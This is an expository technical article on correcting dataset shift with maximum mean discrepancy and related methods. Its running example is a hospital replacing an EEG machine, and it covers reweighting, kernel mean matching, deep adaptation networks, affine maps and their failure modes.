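# Maximum mean discrepancy and Gaussian optimal transport as corrections for dataset shift

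## Dataset shift and the idea of matching feature distributions

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to train a statistical model and the data the model is later used on. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, define it as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs between training and testing, and note that textbook methods assume no such change. One family of remedies changes the data, or the weight given to each example, until the two datasets agree by some numerical measure. One such measure, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the average positions of the two datasets in a space defined by a similarity function called a kernel. Another, Gaussian optimal transport, uses only the datasets' means and covariances to find the way to move one dataset onto the other with the least movement.

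*Towards Backwards-Compatible Data with Confounded Domain Adaptation* (McCarter, 2022) describes a hypothetical hospital that replaces its electroencephalography (EEG) machine, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The hospital has used version 1 of the machine on many patients with seizures and many without, and has used those recordings to build models that diagnose seizures and depression. Recordings from version 2 look different, and the first patients to use it are mostly healthy. The instrument and the mix of patients have therefore changed at the same time.

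The version 1 recordings, with their diagnoses, are the source. The version 2 recordings are the target, and few of them have diagnoses yet. A model receives each recording as a list of numbers, its features $x$, such as the signal's average amplitude in some frequency band. The model predicts the label $y$, which here is whether the patient has seizures.

The joint distribution $p(x,y)$ gives the frequency of every combination of features and label. The marginal distribution $p(x)$ gives the frequency of the features alone, whatever the label. A conditional distribution holds one variable at a fixed value: $p(x \mid y)$ describes the recordings of patients with seizures, or of patients without, while $p(y \mid x)$ gives the probability of seizures for a patient with a particular recording. A diagnostic model estimates $p(y \mid x)$. The joint distribution factors in two ways,

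$$p(x,y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y),$$

and summing over the labels gives $p(x) = \sum_y p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$. The marginal can therefore move because the recordings within each group change, or because the groups change in size.

The mean, $\mu = \mathbb{E}[x]$, is the average feature vector. The covariance matrix, $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^\top]$, has the variance of each feature on its diagonal. Its off-diagonal entries measure how much each pair of features varies together.

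### What changes and what stays fixed

Covariate shift changes $p(x)$ but not $p(y \mid x)$ ("covariate" is the statistical term for a feature). Suppose the hospital keeps version 1 but opens a clinic for older patients. Recordings typical of older people become more common, but the probability of the label given a particular recording stays the same. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) links this pattern to tasks in which the measurement causes the label. One example is the label "abnormal trace", which a neurologist assigns by looking at the recording, using a rule that does not depend on which patients the hospital sees.

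Label shift changes $p(y)$ but not $p(x \mid y)$. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) also lists the name prior probability shift. In the EEG case, the hospital keeps version 1 but starts to refer its severe cases elsewhere. Recordings from patients with seizures look the same as before, but there are fewer of them. A borderline recording is now more likely to come from a healthy patient, so $p(y \mid x)$ changes even though the machine and the disease have not changed.

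Class proportions can differ widely between institutions. According to *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025), 36 of 78 cases in the test set from Duke were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in the iCAD dataset. The patients also differed in age, so this was not label shift alone. Pure label shift may be rare in medicine. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (2024) points out that the prevalence of a disease's causes varies between sites. If seizures mostly follow strokes at one hospital and are mostly inherited at another, and the two kinds look different on an EEG, then $p(x \mid y)$ changes too.

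To describe a change of measurement, Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, write the observed features as $x = m_E(L)$, where $L$ is the underlying state of what is observed and $m_E$ is a mapping that depends on the environment $E$. Here $L$ is the patient's brain activity and $E$ is the version of the machine. The patients and the relation between their brain activity and their diagnoses stay the same, but $m_E$ changes. In an invented example with one feature, version 1 reports the true amplitude in microvolts, $x = L$, and version 2 reports $x = 2L + 10$. With version 2, a model that flags readings above 50 will flag every patient whose true amplitude exceeds 20.

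| Kind of shift | EEG example | $p(x)$ | $p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | same machine, older patients | changes | may change | usually changes | fixed |
| Label shift | same machine, fewer patients with seizures | changes | changes | fixed | changes |
| Change of measurement | new machine, same patients | changes | fixed | changes | usually changes |

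The rows for covariate and label shift follow a similar table in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023); the last row follows from the definition of $m_E$. The literature uses these terms more loosely than the table does. McCarter labels the change of EEG machine "covariate shift", although a reading of 50 means different things on versions 1 and 2, so $p(y \mid x)$ does not stay fixed. Storkey calls a change of measurement "domain shift" in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, and Castro and colleagues call it "acquisition shift".

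The claim that $p(y \mid x)$ stays fixed is meaningful only where both datasets have data. If version 2 produces readings of 200 and version 1 never went above 90, there is no version 1 probability to compare with. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows formally that the usual measure of change in $p(y \mid x)$ is ill-defined when source and target do not cover the same range. The claim also depends on the choice of features. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* gives examples in which a loss of information affects the covariate shift property, so a hospital that reduces an hour of EEG to ten amplitudes may have covariate shift in the raw signal but not in the features.

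Real changes often combine these patterns, as the EEG case does. Castro and colleagues describe a team that develops a prostate cancer model on high-resolution scans of mostly younger men but intends it for clinics with ordinary scanners and patients in a different age range. A model trained on such data may use image quality to predict cancer risk.

### From a discrepancy to a correction

A discrepancy is a number $D(P,Q)$ that measures how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when they agree in the respects it measures. To correct for dataset shift, the analyst makes $D$ small by adjusting the weights on the source examples, a function that transforms the features, or the parameters of a neural network.

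**Reweighting.** The aim is a model $h$ with low average loss on the target. Kouw (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, rewrites that average over the source, where labels exist:

$$R_T(h) = \sum_y \int \ell(h(x),y)\; \frac{p_T(x,y)}{p_S(x,y)}\; p_S(x,y)\,dx .$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss for a single prediction, and the subscripts mark source and target. The ratio is the weight for each source example. Computing it directly requires labels from both domains, but under covariate shift the factor $p(y \mid x)$ cancels and leaves $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$. Under label shift $p(x \mid y)$ cancels and leaves $p_T(y)/p_S(y)$. If half the source patients have seizures and one in ten target patients do, each source recording with seizures gets a weight of $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ and each one without gets $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$.

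To correct for covariate shift, the analyst chooses non-negative weights, averaging about 1, that minimize the discrepancy between the weighted source and the target. When the measure is maximum mean discrepancy, this method is called kernel mean matching. The weights then enter the training loss, so the analyst must train a new model. Storkey argues that covariate shift needs no correction when the model of $p(y \mid x)$ is right, because its predictions at a given $x$ do not depend on how common that $x$ is. He says weighting helps when the model is too simple to fit everywhere, because the weights make it fit best where the target data lie.

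Weights can also become unstable. For a Gaussian source with variance 1 and a Gaussian target with the same mean, Kouw finds that the variance of the weights becomes infinite once the target variance exceeds 2. One recording can then dominate training. In the invented example above, version 2 doubles every amplitude, which quadruples the variance, and its offset of 10 also shifts the mean. A simpler objection for a hospital with a new machine is that reweighting a version 1 recording does not change its features. McCarter excludes reweighting for this reason, since he aims to estimate what the new features would have been on the old machine.

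The analyst can map the features in either direction. In the target-to-source direction, the analyst looks for a function $g$ that gives version 2 recordings the same distribution as version 1 recordings, then runs the old model on $g(x)$ instead of $x$. For the invented machine, the correct map is $g(x) = (x-10)/2$, and the threshold of 50 works again. In the source-to-target direction, the analyst converts the old recordings to match the distribution of version 2, keeps their diagnoses attached, and trains a new model on them. The new model can then be used on version 2 recordings without conversion.

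Peterson, Nieto and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Learning Based on Optimal Transport for Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces*, compare the two directions of matching on EEG systems that decode imagined movements, where the signals drift between a calibration session and later ones. The "forward" method maps the calibration data onto the new session and retrains the classifier. The "backward" method maps the new data onto the calibration session and leaves the classifier unchanged. They estimate the backward map separately from the data because the forward map may not have an inverse. *Sliced-Wasserstein on Symmetric Positive Definite Matrices for M/EEG Signals* (2023) notes that both directions have been used in this field, along with methods that map the two sessions to a common representation.

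The choice of direction depends partly on who controls the model. The seizure and depression models may belong to other organisations, or regulators may not allow changes to them. A single target-to-source map works for both models, and it also lets researchers pool old and new recordings for other purposes, such as relating EEG features to age. In McCarter's version, the map takes only the EEG features as input. Seizure status may help in learning the map, but it can't be an input because it is what doctors want to find out about a new patient. Any error in the map affects every model and analysis that uses its output.

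**Training a network with matching internal features.** A neural network classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns the input into internal features, and a final layer that turns those features into a prediction. During training, the analyst can add a discrepancy to the usual loss,

$$\text{loss on source labels} \;+\; \lambda\, D\big(\text{source internal features},\ \text{target internal features}\big),$$

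where $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy on the source and agreement between the domains. The intended result is a set of features common to both machines, or "domain-invariant" in the words of Orouji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Domain adaptation in small-scale and heterogeneous biological datasets*. This requires a new network. It also discards whatever differs between the machines or has no bearing on the label in training, which makes the features a poor basis for other analyses.

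Eastwood and colleagues keep the old model's final layer fixed and retrain only the extractor, so that its output on target data matches histograms of the source features. The developers saved these histograms before release, so the hospital doesn't need the original recordings. Of all these methods, only the target-to-source map leaves an existing model entirely unchanged.

### The assumption behind matching

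Reweighting, mapping and network training all rely on the idea that once the feature distributions agree, the features mean the same thing, so that a corrected reading of 50 implies the same chance of seizures whichever machine produced it. The method of Eastwood and colleagues makes the distributions agree, $p(g_t(X_t)) \approx p(g_s(X_s))$, where $g_s$ and $g_t$ are the source and target feature extractors. They ultimately want the same brain activity to give the same features on either machine, which means $g_s(m_s(L)) = g_t(m_t(L))$ for every $L$. If the same kinds of patients use both machines, agreement patient by patient implies that the distributions agree, but the distributions can also agree when the features of individual patients do not.

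The one-feature machine shows why. Suppose the true amplitudes are symmetric around 50. The correct map, $(x-10)/2$, reproduces the version 1 distribution exactly, but so does $105 - x/2$, which turns a true amplitude of 30 into 70 and a true amplitude of 70 into 30. A discrepancy that depends only on $p(x)$ gives both maps a perfect score, even though the second reverses the diagnoses. Such a discrepancy also can't detect a change in the labels themselves. If neurologists adopt a new definition of a seizure, $p(y \mid x)$ changes while $p(x)$ stays the same (a form of concept shift), so there is no difference in feature distributions to correct. Orouji and colleagues warn more generally that adaptation succeeds only when the two domains are adaptable, and that otherwise it can do more harm than good.

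In the EEG case, the two machines are used on different kinds of patients. The early version 2 patients are mostly healthy, so a correct map should leave the two marginal distributions unequal, and a method that forces them to match has to distort the recordings. Weaker assumptions, such as generalized label shift and McCarter's confounded shift, require distributions to match only between comparable patients. The following sections test the stronger assumption, that features have the same meaning when their distributions match, for maximum mean discrepancy and Gaussian optimal transport.

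## Maximum mean discrepancy: definition, estimation and the difficulty of minimising it

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two distributions by comparing averages. If recordings from the two EEG machines have different average amplitudes, their distributions differ. If the average amplitudes agree, the average squared amplitudes may still differ, or the share of readings between 40 and 60 microvolts. Each of these comparisons averages some function $f$ of the features over both datasets. MMD is the largest difference that any function in a class $\mathcal F$ can produce:

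$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big(\mathbb E_{x\sim P}[f(x)]-\mathbb E_{z\sim Q}[f(z)]\Big),$$

where $x$ is a feature vector from the source distribution $P$ and $z$ is one from the target distribution $Q$.

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) explains why the choice of function class $\mathcal F$ matters. If $\mathcal F$ contains every bounded continuous function, MMD is zero only when $P=Q$, but it can't be estimated from finite samples. Unless a reading occurs in both samples, some function in $\mathcal F$ equals 1 on every source reading and −1 on every target reading, so the samples look completely different even when they come from the same distribution. The paper uses a class of smooth functions that avoids this problem and still makes MMD zero only when $P=Q$.

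### From functions to mean embeddings

A kernel $k(x,x')$ scores the similarity of two points. The Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2l^2}\right),$$

equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate. The bandwidth $l$ sets the scale: at a distance of $l$ the similarity is 0.61, and at $3l$ it is 0.01.

Every kernel has an associated space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This space contains weighted sums of kernels, $f(t)=\sum_i a_i k(c_i,t)$, with centres $c_i$ and weights $a_i$, and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a weighted sum is $\|f\|^2=\sum_{i,j}a_ia_jk(c_i,c_j)$. A function that changes sharply between nearby points needs large weights of opposite sign, so its norm is large. For MMD, $\mathcal F$ is the unit ball of this space, the set of all functions with norm at most 1. Without a limit on the norm, doubling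 $f$ would double the difference in averages, and there would be no maximum.

The value of any function in the space at a point $x$ is an inner product, $f(x)=\langle f,\phi(x)\rangle$, where $\phi(x)=k(x,\cdot)$ is the feature map of the kernel. Averaging both sides over $P$ gives $\mathbb E[f(x)]=\langle f,\bar\phi_P\rangle$, where $\bar\phi_P=\mathbb E[\phi(x)]$ is the mean embedding of $P$. The difference in averages is therefore $\langle f,\bar\phi_P-\bar\phi_Q\rangle$. Among functions of norm 1, this inner product is largest for the one that points in the same direction as $\bar\phi_P-\bar\phi_Q$, and so

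$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\|\bar\phi_P-\bar\phi_Q\|.$$

The largest difference over a class of functions is thus the distance between two averages. The witness function, which attains this difference, is proportional to $\mathbb E[k(x,t)]-\mathbb E[k(z,t)]$. It is positive where source readings are more common than target readings, after smoothing by the kernel, and negative where they are less common.

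Expanding the squared distance gives a formula that needs only the kernel:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb E[k(x,x')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(x,z)]+\mathbb E[k(z,z')].$$

Here $x'$ and $z'$ are second, independent draws from $P$ and $Q$. The first and last terms are the average similarity within each dataset, and the middle term is the average similarity between them.

For example, let $P$ give +1 or −1 with equal probability, let $Q$ be a standard Gaussian, and take $l=1$. Two draws from $P$ coincide half the time and are 2 apart otherwise, so the first term, their average similarity, is $(1+e^{-2})/2=0.568$. The average similarity is $1/\sqrt3=0.577$ for two draws from $Q$ and $e^{-1/4}/\sqrt2=0.551$ for one draw from each distribution. The squared MMD is $0.568-1.101+0.577=0.044$, and the MMD is 0.21.

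### Which differences a kernel can detect

Both distributions in that example have mean 0 and variance 1. The polynomial kernel $k(x,x')=(1+xx')^2$ gives them an MMD of exactly zero. Multiplying out the kernel shows why. Its feature map is $\phi(x)=(1,\sqrt2\,x,\,x^2)$, so the mean embedding contains the average of $x$, the average of $x^2$ and nothing else:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=2\big(\mathbb E[x]-\mathbb E[z]\big)^2+\big(\mathbb E[x^2]-\mathbb E[z^2]\big)^2 .$$

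Gretton and colleagues describe the same limitation in general terms. A polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance but differ in kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are. With several features, this kernel compares means and covariances, which Gaussian optimal transport also uses. A kernel of degree three adds third moments, and each higher degree adds the next moment.

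Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic, meaning that their MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For the Gaussian kernel in one dimension, the feature map contains every power of $x$, each multiplied by $e^{-x^2/2l^2}$, so the mean embedding contains weighted moments of every order. When $l$ is large compared with the data, the coefficients of the higher powers shrink quickly, and the kernel behaves much like a low-degree polynomial.

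The property concerns exact distributions, but an analyst has only samples. Gretton and colleagues show that no test can guarantee to detect a difference from a fixed number of samples without assumptions about the form of the difference. In their construction, $Q$ consists of a million readings drawn once from $P$. A sample of a thousand readings from $Q$ will, more often than not, contain no repeats, and it is then just like a sample from $P$.

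### Estimating MMD from samples

With $n_S$ source and $n_T$ target examples, replacing each expectation by an average over pairs gives the unbiased estimator

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2_u=\frac{1}{n_S(n_S-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac{2}{n_Sn_T}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,z_j)+\frac{1}{n_T(n_T-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(z_i,z_j).$$

The sums within each dataset leave out the terms with $i=j$, because every point has similarity 1 to itself and including these terms would bias the estimate upwards (by at most $2/n$ for a Gaussian kernel with $n$ examples on each side). Unlike the biased version, the unbiased estimate can be negative, even though the squared MMD it estimates cannot.

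The cost grows with the square of the sample size. For 10,000 recordings from each machine the estimator needs about 200 million kernel evaluations. Gretton and colleagues also give a linear-time estimator, which splits the data into separate groups of two source and two target examples, computes

$$k(x_1,x_2)+k(z_1,z_2)-k(x_1,z_2)-k(x_2,z_1)$$

in each, and averages the results. For the same data this takes 20,000 evaluations and almost no memory, but the estimate is much noisier. A compromise in *B-tests* (2013) computes the quadratic estimator within blocks and averages over the blocks. Blocks of 100 would need about 2 million evaluations here, and moderate blocks can detect differences far better than the linear-time estimator from the same data.

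The error of the biased estimate of MMD shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. If the kernel lies between 0 and $K$, Gretton and colleagues prove that the error exceeds

$$2\left(\sqrt{K/n_S}+\sqrt{K/n_T}\right)+\varepsilon$$

with probability at most $2\exp\!\big(-\varepsilon^2n_Sn_T/2K(n_S+n_T)\big)$. The bound holds for any pair of distributions, and the number of features does not appear in it. When $P=Q$ a tighter bound applies. With a Gaussian kernel and 1,000 examples on each side, the estimate then stays below 0.154 at least 95% of the time, so a value above 0.154 is evidence of a difference (or an alarm for shift in a model already in use). The true MMD of 0.21 between the two-point and Gaussian distributions lies above that threshold. Gretton and colleagues describe these bounds as conservative and recommend thresholds from the estimator's large-sample distribution for greater sensitivity.

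### The bandwidth and the gradient

An analyst can detect shift from the value of MMD alone, but correcting shift by gradient descent also requires the gradient of MMD, which depends strongly on the kernel bandwidth.

Suppose one feature has variance 1 on both machines, but its means are $m$ apart. The difference between two readings from the same machine is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, and between readings from different machines it has mean $m$. Averaging the Gaussian kernel over these differences gives

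$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{2l}{\sqrt{l^2+2}}\left(1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2}{2(l^2+2)}\right)\right),$$

and its derivative with respect to $m$ is

$$\frac{2lm}{(l^2+2)^{3/2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2}{2(l^2+2)}\right).$$

The table gives this derivative as a correction reduces the gap between the means.

| Bandwidth | gradient at $m=10$ | gradient at $m=1$ | gradient at $m=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l=1$ | 0.0000002 | 0.33 | 0.038 |
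| $l=10$ | 0.12 | 0.019 | 0.0019 |
| $l=1000$ | 0.00002 | 0.000002 | 0.0000002 |
| average of the three kernels | 0.040 | 0.12 | 0.013 |

With $l=1$ and $m=10$, readings from different machines have almost no similarity. Moving them slightly closer leaves the similarity near zero, so the squared MMD stays almost flat at about 1.15. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 would need more than a million steps to reduce the gap from 10 to 9.

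With $l=1000$, the kernel is close to 1 for every pair of readings. The squared MMD is only 0.0001 even though the two distributions barely overlap, so MMD values at different bandwidths are not comparable. A larger step size would compensate for the small gradient, because for a very wide kernel the squared MMD is close to $m^2/l^2$ and its gradient points in the right direction. The more serious problem is that the MMD becomes almost insensitive to differences other than the mean. If the means agree but the variances are $a$ and $b$, the squared MMD is about $3(a-b)^2/(4l^4)$, which is roughly $7\times10^{-12}$ for variances of 1 and 4. Each of the three terms in the formula is close to 1, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds them by far more than that.

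Gretton and colleagues set the bandwidth to the median distance between points in the pooled sample, as a compromise between the two extremes. They call this rule a heuristic and the best choice of bandwidth an open question. In the example with $m=10$ and large samples, the median distance is about 5.1 and gives a gradient of about 0.12, compared with 0.14 for the best possible bandwidth, near 7. A single feature with large numerical values can determine the median, which is a reason to standardise the features first. A bandwidth chosen at the start also becomes too wide as the correction proceeds. At $m=0.1$, the gradient for $l=10$ is only a twentieth of the gradient for $l=1$.

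Averaging kernels of several bandwidths avoids having to choose a single one. The three-term formula is linear in the kernel, so the squared MMD of an average of kernels is the average of their squared MMDs. In the last row of the table, the wide kernel supplies the gradient when the distributions are far apart, and the narrow kernel supplies it when they are close. However, the gradient at each stage is smaller than the best single bandwidth would give.

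### Kernel mean matching

Kernel mean matching finds weights for the source examples, as the previous section described. Huang, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, obtain the weights directly by matching the datasets in the kernel's feature space, without estimating either distribution's density. The analyst minimises the squared distance between the weighted source embedding and the target embedding,

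$$\Big\|\frac1{n_S}\sum_iw_i\phi(x_i)-\frac1{n_T}\sum_j\phi(z_j)\Big\|^2=\frac1{n_S^2}\sum_{i,j}w_iw_jk(x_i,x_j)-\frac2{n_Sn_T}\sum_iw_i\sum_jk(x_i,z_j)+\text{constant}.$$

The calculation starts with the similarity between every pair of source recordings and each source recording's total similarity to the target recordings. A standard quadratic programming solver then finds weights that are non-negative and average close to 1, with an upper limit on each weight to stop a few recordings from dominating. The first term on the right penalises weight on source recordings that resemble each other, so near-duplicates share their weight. The second term favours source recordings that resemble many target recordings.

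For example, this recovers the right ratio when a feature has only two values. Suppose half the source recordings and a tenth of the target recordings have the first value, and the kernel similarity between the two values is $c$. If source recordings with the first value get weight $w$ and the others get $2-w$, the objective is $2(1-c)(w/2-0.1)^2$. For any $c$ below 1, the minimum is at $w=0.2$, which is the ratio $0.1/0.5$.

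The bandwidth matters more when there are many distinct values. If it is so narrow that no two recordings resemble each other, the second term vanishes and the penalty on unequal weights gives every recording a weight of 1, so the dataset shift is not corrected. If it is very wide, the weights match little more than the means, and many different sets of weights do that equally well.

*Covariate shift and local learning by distribution matching* (Gretton, Smola and colleagues, 2009), a later chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, reports that the method helps most, and most consistently, when the learning algorithm returns a model simpler than the data suggest. This agrees with Storkey's argument that weights matter when the model cannot fit well everywhere.

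### Deep adaptation networks

Deep adaptation networks apply MMD to the internal features of a neural network. *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (2015) starts from an image network with five convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, followed by three fully connected layers, which combine those patterns into a classification. Early layers tend to compute general features and later layers features specific to the task. The method therefore freezes the first three convolutional layers, lets ordinary training adjust the next two, and matches source and target in the three fully connected layers. It minimises the loss on source labels plus $\lambda$, as before, times the sum of the squared MMDs in those three layers. Each gradient descent step uses a batch of labelled source examples and a batch of unlabelled target examples.

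The kernel is a weighted sum of several kernels, $k=\sum_u\beta_uk_u$. Constraints on the weights $\beta_u$ keep the sum characteristic, and the weights are also chosen to help the kernel tell the two datasets apart. *Multimodal Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) gives reasons for adapting several layers and for using several kernels. More than one layer fails to transfer, so adapting a single layer leaves too much of the difference in place, and different kernels emphasise different statistics of the features.

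### An affine map fitted by gradient descent

The third use of MMD converts each target recording by an affine map, $g(z)=Az+b$, and leaves the source data and the existing model unchanged. The objective is the squared MMD between the converted recordings and the source recordings.

The analyst usually starts from $A=I$ and $b=0$, which leaves the version 2 recordings unchanged. Each step converts them with the current map, computes the witness function

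$$f(t)=\frac1{n_T}\sum_jk(g(z_j),t)-\frac1{n_S}\sum_ik(x_i,t),$$

and takes its gradient at every converted recording. The second term of $f$ pulls each converted recording towards nearby source recordings, and the first pushes converted recordings apart. Apart from a factor of 2, the gradient of the squared MMD with respect to $b$ is the average of $\nabla f(g(z_j))$, and with respect to $A$ it is the average of $\nabla f(g(z_j))\,z_j^\top$. The analyst moves $A$ and $b$ a short distance against these gradients and repeats the process until the MMD stops falling. For a location-scale map, in which $A$ is diagonal, only the diagonal entries change.

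### Local minima

Gradient descent on the MMD can stop at the wrong map. Suppose readings on version 1 cluster around 0 for healthy patients and around 10 for patients with seizures, with clusters of equal size and variance 1. Version 2 adds 10 to every reading, so the correct map subtracts 10. With no correction ($b=0$), healthy patients on version 2 have the same distribution of readings as patients with seizures on version 1. For a bandwidth of 1, the squared MMD is 0.29 with no correction, 0.56 if the map subtracts 5, and 0 if it subtracts 10. Because the MMD rises before it falls, gradient descent from $b=0$ does not move, and the model keeps diagnosing seizures in healthy patients.

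Reweighting doesn't have this problem. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Gradient Flow* (Arbel, Salim and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways of passing from one distribution to another. The first blends them, raising the proportion of one as the other's falls, and squared MMD is convex along such a path. Kernel mean matching changes proportions in this way, so its objective has no false minima. The second moves the points through space, as a map does, and squared MMD is not convex along those paths. In the example, reaching the correct map means pulling healthy patients away from source readings they already match.

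Arbel and colleagues study points that move freely down the gradient of the witness function. The MMD falls at each step if the steps are small enough, but the points can stop too early if the gradient is zero at their current positions, even when the gradient a short distance away would lead them to a better arrangement. They propose evaluating the gradient at a randomly displaced position, $X+\beta U$, where $U$ is Gaussian noise and $\beta$ its size, and then moving the original point. They prove that the MMD converges to zero if the noise satisfies a condition on its size and doesn't shrink too quickly. In an experiment in which one small neural network was trained to reproduce another's outputs, descent without noise failed to reach the best solution. With noise, the training error fell below $10^{-5}$ over a wide range of noise levels.

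That experiment did not involve dataset shift, and its points could move separately, whereas an affine map moves all the recordings together. In *A Gradient Flow Perspective on Minimum MMD Estimation*, Kang, Sharrock and colleagues (2026) study models with a few parameters and consider noise injection hard to combine with them. They pass draws from a simple distribution through a function $G_\theta$ and adjust $\theta$ until the output matches the data. Fitting an affine map has the same form, with the version 2 recordings in place of the simple distribution.

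One example is a mixture of two Gaussians centred at −0.25 and 0.25 with standard deviations of 0.5 and 3, where only the standard deviations are unknown. Plots of the squared MMD show two separate basins at small bandwidths. The second basin probably arises because the centres are so close that swapping the standard deviations gives nearly the same mixture. At large bandwidths the surface has effectively one basin, though it is still not convex.

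They therefore recommend starting with a bandwidth 100 times the final value and shrinking it by at most 1% per step. A large bandwidth also solves the two-cluster example above. With $l=10$, the squared MMD falls steadily from 0.43 with no correction to 0.12 when the map subtracts 5 and 0 when it subtracts 10. Shrinking the bandwidth afterwards restores sensitivity to finer differences. *Deep MMD Gradient Flow without adversarial training* (2024) uses a related idea to generate new samples by moving random points towards real data. It trains a network to distinguish clean from noisy data at every noise level, and adapts the MMD to the noise level as the points approach the data.

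Kang and colleagues also change the direction of each step. They work out how each point would move if it could move freely, then find the change in parameters that comes closest to producing those movements. For an affine map, this is a linear regression of the desired movements on the target features. It has the same effect as giving the target features mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation before using ordinary gradient descent, so a hospital can get most of the benefit by standardising its data.

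In an ecological model with a true starting population of (100, 120), all the methods they compared succeeded from a nearby guess of (90, 90). From (50, 60), only the method with both a shrinking bandwidth and the modified step reached the answer in the iterations allowed. When they tested the two changes separately, the bandwidth schedule mattered more in this model and the modified step more in another. Their convergence proof needs conditions they describe as hard to verify in practice, and they acknowledge that no modified step helps where the gradient with respect to the parameters is zero.

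The simplest remedy is to run the descent from many starting points and keep the map with the lowest MMD. Kang and colleagues compared restarts with their own method in a model of two interacting genes, where a statistical test needs the lowest achievable MMD to reject a wrong model. Ordinary descent from one start rejected the wrong model 28% of the time. A search over several hundred starts raised the rate to 60%, and their method reached 83% from a single start. Restarts help only if the correct map has the lowest MMD, which isn't the case when the two machines record different mixtures of patients.

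### Collapse when both datasets change

A network that gives every recording the same internal features has an MMD of exactly zero, because all three averages in the formula equal 1 and cancel. Minimising the MMD alone does not prevent this collapse. A network can also reduce the MMD by shrinking its features, because multiplying both datasets by $s$ has the same effect as dividing the bandwidth by $s$. In the example with means 10 apart and $l=10$, shrinking all the features by a factor of 100 reduces the squared MMD from 0.77 to 0.0001, the value for $l=1000$, without aligning the two machines any better.

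In deep adaptation networks the loss on source labels discourages constant features, since they cannot separate the classes. But if $\lambda$, the weight on the MMD, is too large, the network can reduce the total objective by giving up some accuracy. The analyst can also recompute the median distance from the current features at each step, so that uniform shrinkage leaves the MMD unchanged. The network can still shrink a single direction along which the machines differ and keep the others. If that direction distinguishes two kinds of target patient but isn't needed to classify the source, the label loss does not prevent this.

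A target-to-source map avoids the problem because it leaves the source fixed. Suppose the source feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the map collapses every target reading to 0. With $l=1$, the squared MMD is then 0.16, whereas a map that matched the source distribution would reduce it to 0.

### Loss of sensitivity with many features

Kernel tests lose power as the number of features grows, which is the subject of *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014). The Gaussian example shows how this happens. Let there be $d$ independent features with variance 1, and let the machines differ by 1 unit in the mean of a single feature. The squared MMD becomes

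$$2\left(\frac{l^2}{l^2+2}\right)^{d/2}\left(1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2(l^2+2)}\right)\right).$$

The squared distance between two recordings is about $2d$, so the median heuristic sets $l^2\approx2d$. The squared MMD is then 0.028 for 10 features, 0.0030 for 100 and 0.00030 for 1,000. The random variation of the estimate also shrinks, but more slowly. With 100 recordings from each machine, the true value is about 11 times the standard deviation of the estimate for 10 features, 3.5 times for 100, and about equal to it for 1,000. To bring the ratio for 1,000 features back up to about 11, the hospital would need about ten times as many recordings.

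The earlier bound on the estimation error still holds here, and it does not depend on the number of features. The absolute error therefore does not grow, but the quantity being estimated becomes very small. Gretton and colleagues report an experiment with Gaussians in which performance improved as features were added. That can happen if every new feature carries some of the difference. With a shift of fixed size in all $d$ features, for example, the signal grows faster than the noise.

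Noise in the MMD estimate makes the direction of gradient descent noisy. Deep adaptation networks estimate MMD from batches, and a fully connected layer may output thousands of features. With 4,096 independent features and 64 examples on each side, a shift of 1 unit in one feature would produce a squared MMD about a third as large as the noise in its estimate. Real internal features are strongly correlated, so the effective number of features is smaller, but larger batches still help.

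Another remedy is to reduce the number of features before matching. The analyst can keep the few combinations that vary most in the source, or the few that the diagnostic model uses, but this may discard a feature that the machine change affects. For a location-scale map, the analyst can fit each feature separately with its own one-dimensional MMD. This avoids the dilution but ignores changes in how the features vary together. A less drastic alternative is to combine several kernels, with weights chosen to separate the datasets, as deep adaptation networks do.

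### Mirror images

For the invented machine of the previous section, MMD is zero for both the correct map, $(x-10)/2$, and its mirror image, $105-x/2$, for any kernel, and more data do not help. Even so, gradient descent from the identity usually finds the correct map here. Suppose the means already agree and the source feature is a standard Gaussian, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the converted readings, with a minus sign if the map reverses their order. For $l=1$, the squared MMD is 0.094 at $s=2$, where version 2 starts, 0 at $s=1$, 0.163 at $s=0$ and 0 again at $s=-1$. The peak at $s=0$ separates the two solutions, so descent with small steps stops at $s=1$. If version 2 had been wired with the opposite polarity, the correct map would be at $s=-1$, and the same procedure would reliably find the wrong one.

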